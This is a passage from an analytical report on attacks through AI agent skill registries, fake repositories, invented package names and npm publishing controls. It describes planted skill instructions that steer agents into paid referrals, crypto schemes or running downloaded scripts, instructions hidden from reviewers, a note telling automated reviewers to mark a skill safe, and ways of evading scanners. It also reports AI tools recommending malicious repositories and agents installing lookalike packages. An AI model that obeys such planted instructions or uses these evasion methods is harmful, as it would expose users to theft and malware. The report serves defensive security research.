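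Two of the skills posed as trading assistants and used the same kind of fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, but with a new server. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other. Another skill contained known malware in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. The security company JFrog had described it publicly in March, yet users could still download it in mid-May. ClawHub could have removed it by following up JFrog's report, without improving its scanners.

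The other two made money from the authority that users had given their agents. One presented itself as a financial adviser for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering a question, the agent had to download a list of about 60 products from an outside server that the publisher controlled. The skill's instructions then required the agent to use links that credited the publisher for referrals. The publisher could change the list without releasing a new version of the skill.

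Referral links are common on the web, where readers can often see who is recommending a product and why. Here the agent wrote the recommendation, so a user would probably think it was neutral advice.

The last skill enrolled agents in a cryptocurrency scheme. The agents paid into a wallet controlled by the operator, who would buy a new token at its lowest price before giving the agents any. The token then went on public sale, where outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for genuine demand. That would let the operator sell at a profit and leave the buyers with the losses. Unit 42 mentions several launches but doesn't say how many agents were involved or how much money was lost.

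OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

### Which rules would have stopped these attacks

Control over names would have stopped only a small part of the ClawHavoc campaign. Of the campaign's 335 skills, Koi found 29 with names that resembled ClawHub's own, such as "clawhubb", and 17 that claimed to work with Google Workspace, together 14% of the total. Most of the rest had descriptive names like "wallet-tracker", which no company could reasonably reserve.

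Digests and signatures would have been even less useful, because these skills were harmful from their first version. Pinning would not have constrained the financial adviser skill either, because its product list could change without any change to the skill's files.

A rule on outside downloads fits the main attack much better, because nearly all of ClawHavoc depended on such downloads. The detectors used by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found suspicious downloads in all 76 skills the team had confirmed as malicious, in 10.9% of ClawHub skills overall, and in none of the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh. The team recommends holding any skill with a critical finding until someone has reviewed it. Popular skills are an easy test for false alarms, so the rule would probably delay more legitimate publishers than the skills.sh result suggests.

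The financial adviser would require a broader rule, because product data can steer an agent as effectively as code. ClawHub could ban skills from loading outside content, but that would also block weather forecasts and live prices. Requiring publishers to disclose commissions would be less restrictive. The most direct safeguard against the cryptocurrency scheme would be for OpenClaw to require the user's approval before an agent sends money. This would work even if every scanner had passed the skill, as long as the user understood what they were approving.

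Holding publishers accountable would have limited the scale of ClawHavoc. One account published 354 of the 386 malicious skills on 31 January, so suspending it early that day could have prevented most of the damage. Identity checks would also have made it harder to get a replacement account, but they would not have stopped a patient attacker from publishing one convincing skill under a stolen or purchased identity.

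### The case for easy publication

OpenClaw's maintainers have to consider users who find safeguards frustrating. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral meet the maintainers building and securing it*, Steinberger calls it "a hard game to find the right balance" between convenience and safe defaults. In the article's example, the team drew complaints when it tightened restrictions on the agent's workspace. Publishers may also complain about delays and rejected uploads.

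If ClawHub blocked every skill that ClawScan rated suspicious, it would lose 38% of its catalogue (25,504 of the 67,453 skills in the May snapshot). Many useful skills need passwords or run commands, so OpenClaw's *Security Audits* treats such powers as acceptable if the publisher discloses them and they fit the skill's purpose. Manual review would also be difficult at this scale. If 13.4% of the May catalogue had critical findings, the rate that Snyk's researchers measured in February, reviewers would have about 9,000 skills to examine.

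These are good reasons to avoid blocking skills on weak evidence, but they do not justify unlimited uploads from new accounts. With a limit of ten new skills per account per day, the attacker who published 354 on 31 January would have needed 36 accounts to publish them that day. Such a limit would rarely affect ordinary contributors, since the median publisher in *Beyond Maliciousness* had one listing.

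## A test skill that passed every security scanner

Scanning is the main alternative to strict rules for publishers. A registry can let anyone publish and then filter out harmful entries, so honest publishers don't have to prove who they are or wait for a reviewer. ClawHub took this approach with partners such as VirusTotal and NVIDIA, but Unit 42 still found harmful skills there. How much a registry can rely on scanning depends on how many attacks the scanners miss and how many legitimate entries they flag.

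### AIR's experiment

On 22 June 2026, the security firm AIR published the results of a test in which it released a fake skill to the public. The skill, brand-landingpage, offered to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, a design tool from Google. AIR's researchers say the preparation took less than an hour.

The Hacker News (2026) describes how AIR made the skill look trustworthy. AIR submitted it to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so anyone who looked it up saw the repository's stars. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones built into the marketplace skills.sh.

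The skill contained no harmful code. It told the agent to install Stitch's software kit by following the documentation at a link to a domain that AIR controlled. At first, the link showed Google's real documentation. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. Based on these messages, AIR counted about 26,000 agents that it had reached.

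*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) examines the wording of the skill's instructions, which told the agent to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing, and avoid bothering the user with technical details. An honest author might write the same instructions for a new software kit that changes often. Only the documentation's address was wrong, and a user would have to know the real one to notice.

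### Why the scanners missed it

These scanners assess the files in a skill. When they scanned AIR's skill, the harmful instructions did not exist yet, and even a scanner that followed the link would have found Google's documentation. Because the skill's files never changed, rescanning them every day or pinning the skill to its reviewed version would not have helped either.

Regularly revisiting the links would have let a scanner detect AIR's change, but a website's operator can show scanners a different page from the one everyone else sees. Banning outside installation pages would block many legitimate skills, because skills commonly link to current documentation.

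Requiring the user's approval would be a more direct safeguard, as with the cryptocurrency scheme on ClawHub. If the agent had asked before running the downloaded script, the attack would have paused there. Some users would still have agreed, because they had chosen the skill and expected it to install something.

Attackers can also get past a scanner without using an outside page. Three weeks before AIR's report, according to The Hacker News, the security firm Trail of Bits bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners in skills.sh. The firm concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a harmful skill until it passes. If a scanner is freely available, as Cisco's is, the attacker can do this privately and upload only the version that passes.

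### What outsiders could confirm

Hoppe traced the submission, its review and the skill's file on GitHub, where the file was still public on 23 September. There is therefore evidence besides AIR's word that the repository accepted the skill. Trail of Bits' work independently supports the claim that the scanners can be beaten.

The figure of 26,000 agents reached comes only from AIR, since no one else received the emails. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* notes that AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace and promoted it at the end of its report. Nobody outside the firm has confirmed the figure, or AIR's claims that some agents were on corporate accounts and that it could have taken full control of every agent.

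The experiment also can't show how much the clean verdicts helped the skill spread, because AIR combined them with a popular repository and paid advertising. Many people who clicked on an Instagram advertisement may never have looked at a scan result.

### Attacks in registries that already scan

AIR's skill was a single case designed to succeed, but wider searches show that ordinary attacks also get through. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that lists a skill's sensitive operations, such as reading a password file or sending data to a server, and works out which of them handle the same data. A language model then judges whether the resulting chain is malicious. This can catch an attack spread over several files. In the paper's example, the instructions ask the agent to prepare a troubleshooting bundle, a settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to it,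 and a script uploads the result.

The team ran the scanner, MalSkills, on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and the researchers manually reviewed these and confirmed 400 as malicious. Of the 400, 262 came from three registries that already screened their skills: 230 from ClawHub, 25 from Skills Directory and 7 from skills.sh. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings. Some of the 230 ClawHub skills may no longer have been available, because the ClawHub sample came partly from its GitHub archive.

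Wang and colleagues also tested six scanners on 100 known malicious skills from ClawHub and 100 popular honest ones.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Honest skills wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MalSkills | 92% | 5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 96% | 23% |
| Caterpillar | 82% | 40% |
| Skill-Sec-Scan | 40% | 50% |
| MASB | 9% | 10% |
| Nova-Proximity | 4% | 25% |

Cisco's rates exclude nine skills for which its scanner returned no clear verdict. Three of the six scanners flagged benign skills more often than malicious ones. MalSkills, the researchers' own tool, had the best overall result, but its performance depends on the language model it uses. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of a version of GPT-5.3, it caught only 70% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 14% of the benign ones.

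All the malicious skills in this test came from previously reported attacks, so they were probably easier to recognise than new ones. A University of Luxembourg study, *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026), supports this suspicion. The team scanned about 134,000 skills from three marketplaces. A small language model picked out the passages that most strongly drew its attention as instructions, and a larger model judged only those passages. The team then reviewed 359 flagged skills by hand and confirmed 131 as malicious. Of these, 82 posed as harmless tools, and the existing scanners in the comparison, including Cisco's, had missed most of them.

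The Luxembourg paper reports a precision of 83% for its detector, meaning that 83% of the skills it flagged were really malicious. This doesn't match the paper's counts, by which 36% of the reviewed skills were malicious, or 59% if tools made for attacking other systems are included.

Malicious skills are hard to detect partly because many contain no malicious code. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 skills that users submitted to VirusTotal. It judged 6,637 of them malicious, and in 62% of those the attack consisted entirely of ordinary written instructions. That 18.5% malicious share is not an estimate for any registry, because people are more likely to submit files they already suspect.

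In 90 of the malicious skills, the author had also hidden the instructions from human readers. VirusTotal found 56 skills with the instructions after a long run of blank lines, 28 with them in comments that GitHub does not display, and 6 that used invisible characters. One skill for writing sales emails had 672 blank lines followed by an instruction to copy every message to an outside address. Another contained a note telling automated reviewers to mark it as safe.

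Scanners can counter these tricks by reading the raw file and removing blank lines and invisible characters first. That would do little about the other 98.6% of the malicious skills, where the harmful instruction or code is in plain view. To catch those, a scanner has to distinguish theft from a legitimate request to send a file somewhere, such as one a backup tool might make.

### Skills that are harmful only together

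A scanner that checks one skill at a time can't detect risks that arise when an agent combines several. Suppose a user installs one skill that reads local files and another that posts messages online. Both do ordinary jobs, but an agent with both can post the contents of a private file. It might do this by mistake, or because it has read a web page containing an attacker's instructions.

*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) reports that 70.5% of 1,520 skills appeared able to send data over the internet and 45.6% to read files. These shares are probably too high, because the researchers' software also counted skills that only mentioned these abilities. Their policy already flagged any single skill that could do both, but the 651 skills that passed still formed 211,575 pairs to check. The 67,453 skills on ClawHub in May would form about 2.3 billion pairs, not counting groups of three.

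*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) narrows the search by checking whether data can pass from one skill to the next through the agent. The researchers identified 612 risky chains, using a language model to confirm them. Cisco's scanner had rated every skill safe in 84 of these chains (13.7%) and at least one skill unsafe in 522 others. A registry that blocked everything the scanner flagged would therefore break most of the chains, but it would also remove many legitimate skills, given the error rate in Wang and colleagues' test.

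A risky chain of skills makes an attack possible, but some agents are much more likely than others to carry it out. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested agents with two skills, one that found specific targets and one that could act on them. On average across the models, the attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases with neutral instructions and 35.9% with explicit ones. It succeeded more than 90% of the time with DeepSeek-V4 and less often with Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

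A registry doesn't control which model or other skills a user has installed, so it is badly placed to prevent these attacks. The client has information about both. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) proposes checking each new skill against those already installed. According to the paper, no known open-source scanner both examined a skill by itself and checked it against the others.

### Honest skills that scanners flag

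Stricter scanning would catch more attacks, but many scanners already flag a large share of skills. *Context Matters*, a study from two Austrian universities, covers 238,180 skills. The marketplaces' own scanners had flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory.

Much of this variation comes from the scanners. When the team ran Cisco's scanner on both ClawHub and skills.sh, it flagged similar shares, 16.7% and 14.0%. Five scanners each examined the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh, and at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. Of those, 6,032 were flagged by only one scanner and 33 by all five. A registry that blocked every skill with at least one flag would remove 31% of this sample, while one that required all five scanners to agree would remove 0.1%.

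Some disagreement between scanners is useful, because some look for known malware and others for risky instructions. In the ClawHub data from Koc and colleagues, VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub rated malicious, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged only 14. But SkillSpector flagged 19,209 of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub rated suspicious. These numbers do not show which scanner is more accurate, because ClawHub's verdict uses both results.

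The Austrian team tested whether flagged skills still looked dangerous when viewed alongside the repository they came from. A skill that restarts servers may look alarming by itself, but it makes sense in a repository for server administration. The researchers drew a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-based analysis had rated high-risk, and could compare 2,887 skill-repository pairs. Only 15 of these pairs (0.52%) remained suspicious.

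That figure is the malicious share of skills already flagged as high-risk, not of all 238,180 skills. It also excludes ClawHub, whose skills had no GitHub repository to compare. To validate the method, two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and judged all of them benign. With a sample that small, the malicious share could still be as high as about 15%.

Comparing skills with their repositories works better for clearing honest publishers than for catching careful attackers, who can write a project to match the skill. AIR's skill would probably have done well in this comparison because it sat in a popular repository with many other skills. The researchers acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could build a harmless-looking repository and hide the attack elsewhere.

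### Honest publishers blocked for each attacker caught

When malicious skills are rare, most of the skills that even a good scanner flags are harmless. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET judged more than 3,000 of about 900,000 skills to be directly malicious, or roughly 0.3%. Wang and colleagues confirmed 400 malicious skills, also about 0.3% of their collection. Both searches must have missed some, so 0.5% is a reasonable rate to assume in an example.

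Suppose a registry has 10,000 skills, of which 50 are malicious. Its scanner catches 92% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, the rates measured for MalSkills in the six-scanner test. If the registry blocks everything the scanner flags, it stops 46 malicious skills and 498 legitimate ones, or almost 11 legitimate for each malicious one. The table adds a case with the rates measured for Cisco's scanner, and one in which 12% of skills are malicious, the share Koi found on ClawHub at the start of February.

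| Assumed malicious share | Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Malicious skills blocked | Honest skills blocked | Honest skills blocked per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 92% | 5% | 46 | 498 | 10.8 |
| 0.5% | 96% | 23% | 48 | 2,289 | 47.7 |
| 12% | 92% | 5% | 1,104 | 440 | 0.4 |

The last column is (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*), where *p* is the malicious share, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. At a malicious share of 0.5%, a scanner that catches 92% of malicious skills must keep its false-alarm rate below about 0.46% to block fewer honest skills than malicious ones.

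The ratio is worse when counted by publisher instead of by skill. Honest publishers typically have one listing, while attackers upload in bulk, so the 46 malicious skills might come from a few accounts and the 498 honest ones from several hundred people.

MalSkills did much better in practice than the example suggests. Across the seven registries, it wrongly flagged 220 skills, about 0.15% of the total, and correctly flagged 400. The popular skills in the six-scanner test may have contained more of the installation steps and automation that it tends to wrongly flag as attacks. But a scanner can always reduce false alarms by flagging less, and the team reviewed only flagged skills, so nobody knows how many attacks MalSkills missed.

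The best response to a flag therefore depends on how common attacks are at the time. During a mass upload like the one in February, automatic blocking would have stopped far more malicious skills than legitimate ones. When attacks are rarer, it is better to examine a flagged skill more closely than to block it. The Austrian team's repository comparison cost about one cent per skill, so if all 544 flagged skills in the first example had repositories, checking them would cost around $5. At that price, a registry has little excuse for blocking an honest publisher because of a scanner's flag alone.

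## Fake and invented names that AI agents pick up

Scanners examine an entry's contents, but an agent first has to decide which entry to fetch. It may find a fake project whose name and description match the request. It may also ask for a component by an invented name, and anyone who has registered that name can supply what the agent fetches.

### The FakeGit campaign

*AgentBaiting* (Island, 20 July 2026) describes a campaign called FakeGit that spread malware through fake GitHub projects. Island, a security company that sells a browser for businesses, counted about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 accounts. More than 800 of the repositories posed as skills or MCP servers. The AI-themed part of the campaign peaked in April.

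The attackers copied real projects or made up new ones, then added a download link. They advertised one repository as a way to connect agents to Databricks, a data platform, through 263 tools. Its ZIP file contained only a launcher, a renamed program for running scripts, and a malicious script disguised as a text file, with no MCP server. Opening the launcher started a chain of malware that stole passwords and logged-in browser sessions.

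Island measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. That figure covers the whole campaign, not just the skills and MCP servers, and it doesn't measure how many computers the malware infected.

A limit on uploads per account would have slowed ClawHavoc but done almost nothing against FakeGit, which averaged little more than one repository per account. GitHub would have needed to make accounts harder to create, or to notice that thousands of them were distributing ZIP files with the same structure.

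### What misled people and agents

Some of the fakes imitated real projects to exploit their reputation. The original awesome-claude-skills collection has more than 67,000 stars on GitHub. The attackers' copy had the same name and 63 stars, enough to look established to anyone who hadn't seen the original. Another fake came from an account called Naveenkm007, whose profile closely copied that of a real developer, Naveenkm07.

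Island also tested whether AI tools would find the fakes without being given a link. It asked Claude Code for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts. In one run, Claude Code recommended a legitimate repository but offered a malicious one as an alternative, repeating that repository's instructions to download a program and click past any security warning. In other runs, it noticed the suspicious contents and refused to recommend the malicious repository.

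When asked for a free Walmart MCP server, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository, walmart-mcp, as the best option. It had only five stars, so popularity probably had little to do with the choice. Its name matched the request almost exactly, and its description fit what the user wanted.

These were a few selected examples, and Island doesn't report how often each tool failed. In all of them, the tool gave a person a link or instructions but installed nothing itself. The tests therefore show that agents can find and recommend these fakes, but not how often an agent working alone would run one.

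### How one false entry becomes many

The campaign's skills and MCP servers appeared more than 600 times in public catalogues, including LobeHub, Glama, MCP.so and MCP Market. Island couldn't tell which listings the catalogues had created automatically and which the attackers had submitted.

Automatic indexing makes it easy for fake projects to spread. A catalogue's software finds a new repository on GitHub, copies its name and description, and publishes a page about it. Other catalogues do the same, or copy from the first one. Some also reproduce the project's documentation. Glama's page for a fake Gmail server, for example, included the attackers' installation instructions and the link to their ZIP file.

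An agent that searches the web may then find four sites describing the same project in the same terms. All four repeat one attacker's text, so they are weaker evidence that the project is real than four independent reviews would be. Neither an agent nor a person can easily detect the copying unless each catalogue states where its information came from and whether anyone checked it.

Copies also complicate removal. If GitHub deletes a repository, download links to files stored there stop working, but the catalogue pages may remain. If the attacker keeps the file on another server, those pages can still lead people to it. Catalogues could fix much of this by regularly checking the original repository and hiding their page when it disappears. This would make very little work for honest publishers, whereas ending automatic indexing would make more, since a new developer would have to submit the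 same project to every catalogue.

### Package names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend packages that have never existed. The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that several of these invented names came up repeatedly, and published a harmless package under one of them, huggingface-cli. According to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, it received 30,000 downloads in three months. Registering such a name to distribute malware is called slopsquatting. Nesbitt (2025) traces the term to a conversation in April 2025.

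*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, was the first large study of invented package names. The team had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half the prompts came from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The team collected package names from installation commands in the output and also asked each model which packages it would need. Of the 2.23 million names, 19.7% were not on PyPI or npm.

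An attacker can exploit an invented name only if models repeat it. One study took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. The names that came back every time are the dangerous ones, because an attacker can find them in advance by asking the model ordinary questions.

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026). In November, Churilov replaced the earlier results after checking every name against the live registries. The correction lowered each model's rate by about a fifth, partly because the earlier versions had counted some correct code as wrong.

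| Study | Model | Package names that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open models, average | 21.7% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT models, average | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, the best result | 3.59% |
| Churilov | GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% |
| Churilov | DeepSeek V3.2, an open model | 4.80% |
| Churilov | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% |
| Churilov | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% |
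| Churilov | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% |

The best open models have caught up, but the lowest rate of invented names has hardly changed in two years. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names only from the models' answers and did not ask for a separate list of packages. The prompts were also public by then, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

Attackers have been slow to use these names. By November, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the five models invented, or about 1%. At least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

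### Agents that fetch what they name

Churilov's models only wrote code, but an agent can also check a name before using it, which helps a great deal if it does. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GitHub repositories. A repository's full address includes its owner's account name, but people usually remember only the project's name, so the model has to fill in the rest.

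Without tools, six models gave the wrong address in 92.4% of attempts for ten popular repositories created in 2025. For five famous older repositories, the rate was 0.9%, probably because their addresses were in the training data. Three models then ran in the coding agent Cursor CLI, which skipped the web search in about a third of runs. The agent got the address right 93.4% of the time when it searched first and wrong 99.1% of the time when it didn't.

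Skills on ClawHub had a similar problem. A skill's displayed title can differ from its registered identifier, so a user who asks for "Acme Invoice Reader" may need the skill registered as acme-inv. The researchers asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills by their titles, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts, it chose an identifier that nobody had registered. The researchers had picked skills with confusing names, so this isn't the failure rate for ClawHub as a whole.

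Published documentation can also name packages that nobody owns. Many companies now post a file called llms.txt, which describes their website for AI agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found unclaimed names in these files on 120 domains. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that after the researchers registered one of the names, a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour. The agent had followed its instructions correctly, so a model that never invented a name would have made the same mistake.

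Agents are better at spotting obvious misspellings of package names than subtle ones. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested nine combinations of coding tool and model by asking them to set up projects whose files contained wrong package names. The agents avoided obvious typing errors, such as "tranformers", in 268 of 270 runs, but ran the installation command for subtler variants, such as "azurecore" for azure-core, in 53 of 270. Cursor accounted for 28 of those 53 runs, while Claude Opus 4.8 made no such mistake in either of the two tools that ran it.

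The results depended on the tool as well as the model. When the project's files contained a plausible explanation for a strange name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to install it in 12 of 30 runs in Claude Code and in none of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. In most of the failures involving names, the agent noticed the problem only after running the command, by which time any malicious installation script would already have run.

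### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to check that a package exists before installing it. This stops an agent from requesting a missing name, but it fails once an attacker has registered that name. The check can also approve the wrong package. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of a model that recommends "tabula" for extracting tables from PDF files. The right package is tabula-py, but "tabula" also exists, as a package that formats text tables and was last released in 2012. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a test of coding models that run on a user's own computer, about half of the 179 suspicious names existed on PyPI.

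Better defences differ in who applies them and in how much they ask of newcomers.

| Defence | Who applies it | Cost to a new, honest publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Search before fetching | The client | Fewer installations while the project ranks low in search |
| Verified namespaces | The registry | Setting up and proving control of an account or domain |
| Reserved names | The registry | Some good names are unavailable |
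| Minimum age | The client or the registry | No installations under the rule until the wait ends |
| Approved list | The user's organisation | No installations there until someone reviews the project |

Spira and colleagues recommend that clients make agents search before fetching anything. Their results support this for invented addresses, but the AI tools in Island's tests found the FakeGit repositories by searching. A search therefore needs to end by checking the publisher as well as the name.

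Verified namespaces make that check possible, but the attacker behind Naveenkm007 controlled that account and would have passed. An agent benefits only if it already has Naveenkm07 as its target, for example because the user supplied the full name.

Spira and colleagues also suggest that platforms could forbid two owners from using the same repository name. This would have blocked the fake awesome-claude-skills, but it would have serious drawbacks. GitHub users could no longer keep their own copies of projects under the original name, as they routinely do. Newcomers would find most simple names taken, and the rule would reward squatters.

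#### Reserved names

A registry can reserve a name by refusing to let anyone register it, or by redirecting requests to the package that people probably meant. Churilov's data suggest that reserving a short list of names would cover many of the cases. All five models invented the same 104 names, which make up less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. PyPI already prohibits some names, and its security team told Churilov that its rules left 41 names on an earlier version of the list open to registration. That version had more than 100 Python names, so the existing rules covered over half.

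Registries can find more of these names because their logs record requests for packages that don't exist, but the list would need constant updates as models and projects change. A broader rule against lookalike names would quickly become unfair because it would also block many legitimate new names. PyPI has about 857,000 packages and npm about 4.2 million, so many new names would be within two character changes of an existing package, as 81 of the 104 shared names are.

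Platforms disagree about whether they are responsible for preventing this. GitHub told Spira and colleagues that creating repositories under available names is "expected behavior" and not a security flaw. ClawHub accepted that invented identifiers are a supply-chain risk and was considering reserved aliases and stricter checks on similar names. It also argued that its scanning would stop a malicious skill from using the name, but this is a weak assurance given how many attacks have passed its scanners.

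#### Minimum age

A minimum-age rule makes a client refuse anything published too recently, for example in the last seven days. The wait gives researchers and scanners time to find malware before most users can install it. Researchers can inspect a package without using it, so the rule doesn't depend on other people becoming victims first.

The right waiting period depends on how quickly someone notices a fake. ClawHub began removing the ClawHavoc skills three days after the largest upload, well within a seven-day wait. But a FakeGit repository created at the end of April was about 80 days old when Island published its report, so the same wait would have let it through.

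The result of an age check also depends on whether the client measures the age of the package or of the version. A new package under an invented name fails both checks. A harmful update to an old package fails only the version check, and the abandoned "tabula" passes both.

A week's delay is a modest burden for a new publisher because it requires no money, documents or reviewer. The delay is more serious when a new version fixes a security flaw. *YUL* (2026) presents a tool that blocks outdated packages before a coding agent adds them to a project. A client that applied both the delay and this block could reject the old version as unsafe and the new one as too recent. It would need an exception for security fixes, and should grant one only if a warning about the flaw has been published. Otherwise, an attacker could skip the wait by calling a malicious update a security fix.

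#### Approved lists

With an approved list, agents can install only components that someone has reviewed. Island recommends that companies keep such a list and test each new component on an isolated machine without passwords or company data. Most FakeGit packages would have failed a basic review, since a skill or MCP server has no good reason to come as a disguised Windows program. The list also stops agents from installing a component under an invented name, because that name isn't on it.

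The list has to specify each component's source as well as its name. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, some project files sent agents to an unfamiliar package registry on the public internet, and six of the nine combinations of tool and model used it in every run. A list with only the name "httpclient" would have allowed this, because the attacker's package could have the same name. Bagmar and Saraf found that most of these gaps can be closed by a fixed program that checks names, sources and versions before installation, and applies the same checks whichever model the agent uses.

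Approved lists are the strongest of these defences, but they also put new developers at the greatest disadvantage. A company's reviewers will look first at components from large, familiar suppliers and may never get to one from an unknown developer, who may also need a separate review at every company. Registries could reduce this burden by publishing reviews that other organisations can reuse, each tied to the digest of the version the reviewer examined.

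## npm: from optional protections to defaults

A company can approve the right package from the right publisher and still install malware if an attacker has stolen the publisher's credentials. In September 2025, a worm (self-spreading malware) used stolen credentials to move through npm. Since then npm, which GitHub owns, has turned several optional protections into defaults and made a few compulsory. Developers of MCP servers often publish their code on npm, so these changes also affect many agent components.

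### How stolen tokens spread a worm

A program that publishes to npm can log in with a token, a string of characters that replaces a password. Many projects kept a token in their build system, the service that tests and packages their code, to release new versions automatically.

The Shai-Hulud worm took advantage of this. *Rok po Shai-Hulud* (Heglas, 2026) describes how it started from an installation script, which npm ran automatically when someone installed an infected package. The worm collected tokens from the machine and used them to publish infected versions of more packages. Each new installation could supply more tokens, so the worm kept spreading without its author's help.

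Heglas cites a warning from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that the worm had compromised more than 500 packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and over 500 malicious versions. The figures may differ because CISA counted versions rather than packages, or because SecurityWeek counted earlier.

npm accepted these releases because each came with a valid token, and a token doesn't show whether its owner or a thief is using it. Most of npm's later changes either make tokens less useful to steal or require a person to confirm what a token has done.

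### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing, which npm opened to everyone in July 2025, lets maintainers publish packages without a stored token. The maintainer first tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow in it may release the package. A workflow is a file of instructions for an automated build. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. If the statement matches the maintainer's settings, npm returns a credential that expires within minutes, and the workflow uses it to publish the new version. According to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025), the release gets provenance unless the publisher opts out.

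With trusted publishing, a worm that searches the build system finds no lasting npm token. But switching to trusted publishing doesn't cancel tokens that a maintainer created earlier and left on a laptop. *Stop rotating npm tokens delete them*, the blockchain company Optimism's account of its own migration, warns that npm will still accept a valid token from anywhere else unless the registry is set to refuse it.

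Trusted publishing also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the approved workflow. The security company CloudSEK linked one campaign to a compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance, according to *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026). Heglas reports that in August 2026 another worm spread to hundreds of packages, some with more than 150 million weekly downloads, after an attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account. An attacker with that access can often edit the workflow and use the approved system to release malware.

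### Staged publishing

Staged publishing, which npm made generally available on 22 May 2026, requires a human maintainer to approve a release before anyone can install it. npm's *Staged publishing* describes the procedure. The build system uploads the finished package to a queue without needing a second factor (a proof of identity beyond the password, such as a passkey), and npm scans the package for malware. A maintainer can then download and inspect the files, and must use a second factor to approve the release.

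GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends using trusted publishing and staged publishing together, with approval from a trusted device. Trusted publishing controls which system can queue a version, and staged publishing controls who can approve its release, so an attacker would have to compromise the workflow and also pass the maintainer's second-factor check.

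npm's term for the second-factor step is "proof-of-presence", and presence is all it proves. A maintainer can approve up to 100 packages on npm's website with one confirmation and one second-factor check. Someone who does this every Friday may not open a single file. Even so, the step would probably have slowed Shai-Hulud a great deal, because its infected versions would have waited in queues where maintainers could notice releases they hadn't made.

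### What a fully automated publisher can still do

An AI agent that maintains a weather server may need to release a fix at three in the morning. Its owner's publishing setup determines whether it has to wait for a person.

| Way of publishing | Does a person confirm each release? | From January 2027, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing, staging only | Yes, in the queue | No change |
| Trusted publishing with direct publishing switched on | No | No change announced |
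| Stage-only token | Yes, in the queue | No change |
| Token that bypasses the second factor | No | Can only stage |

npm therefore still allows fully automated releases, but a person has to choose them. Under a rule in GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), a trusted publishing configuration can stage packages by default, while direct publishing needs a separate choice for each configuration. Changing those settings requires an interactive second-factor check, so an agent that holds only a token can't give itself the power to publish directly.

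New packages are a partial exception. A maintainer can set up trusted publishing only for a package that already exists, so an agent can't use it to release a package under a new name. But an agent can stage a new package, and npm then creates a public placeholder under that name before anyone approves the contents. A program with a suitable token could apparently reserve names this way, including the invented names that AI models tend to recommend. Nobody could install malware from an empty placeholder, but the name would no longer be available to others.

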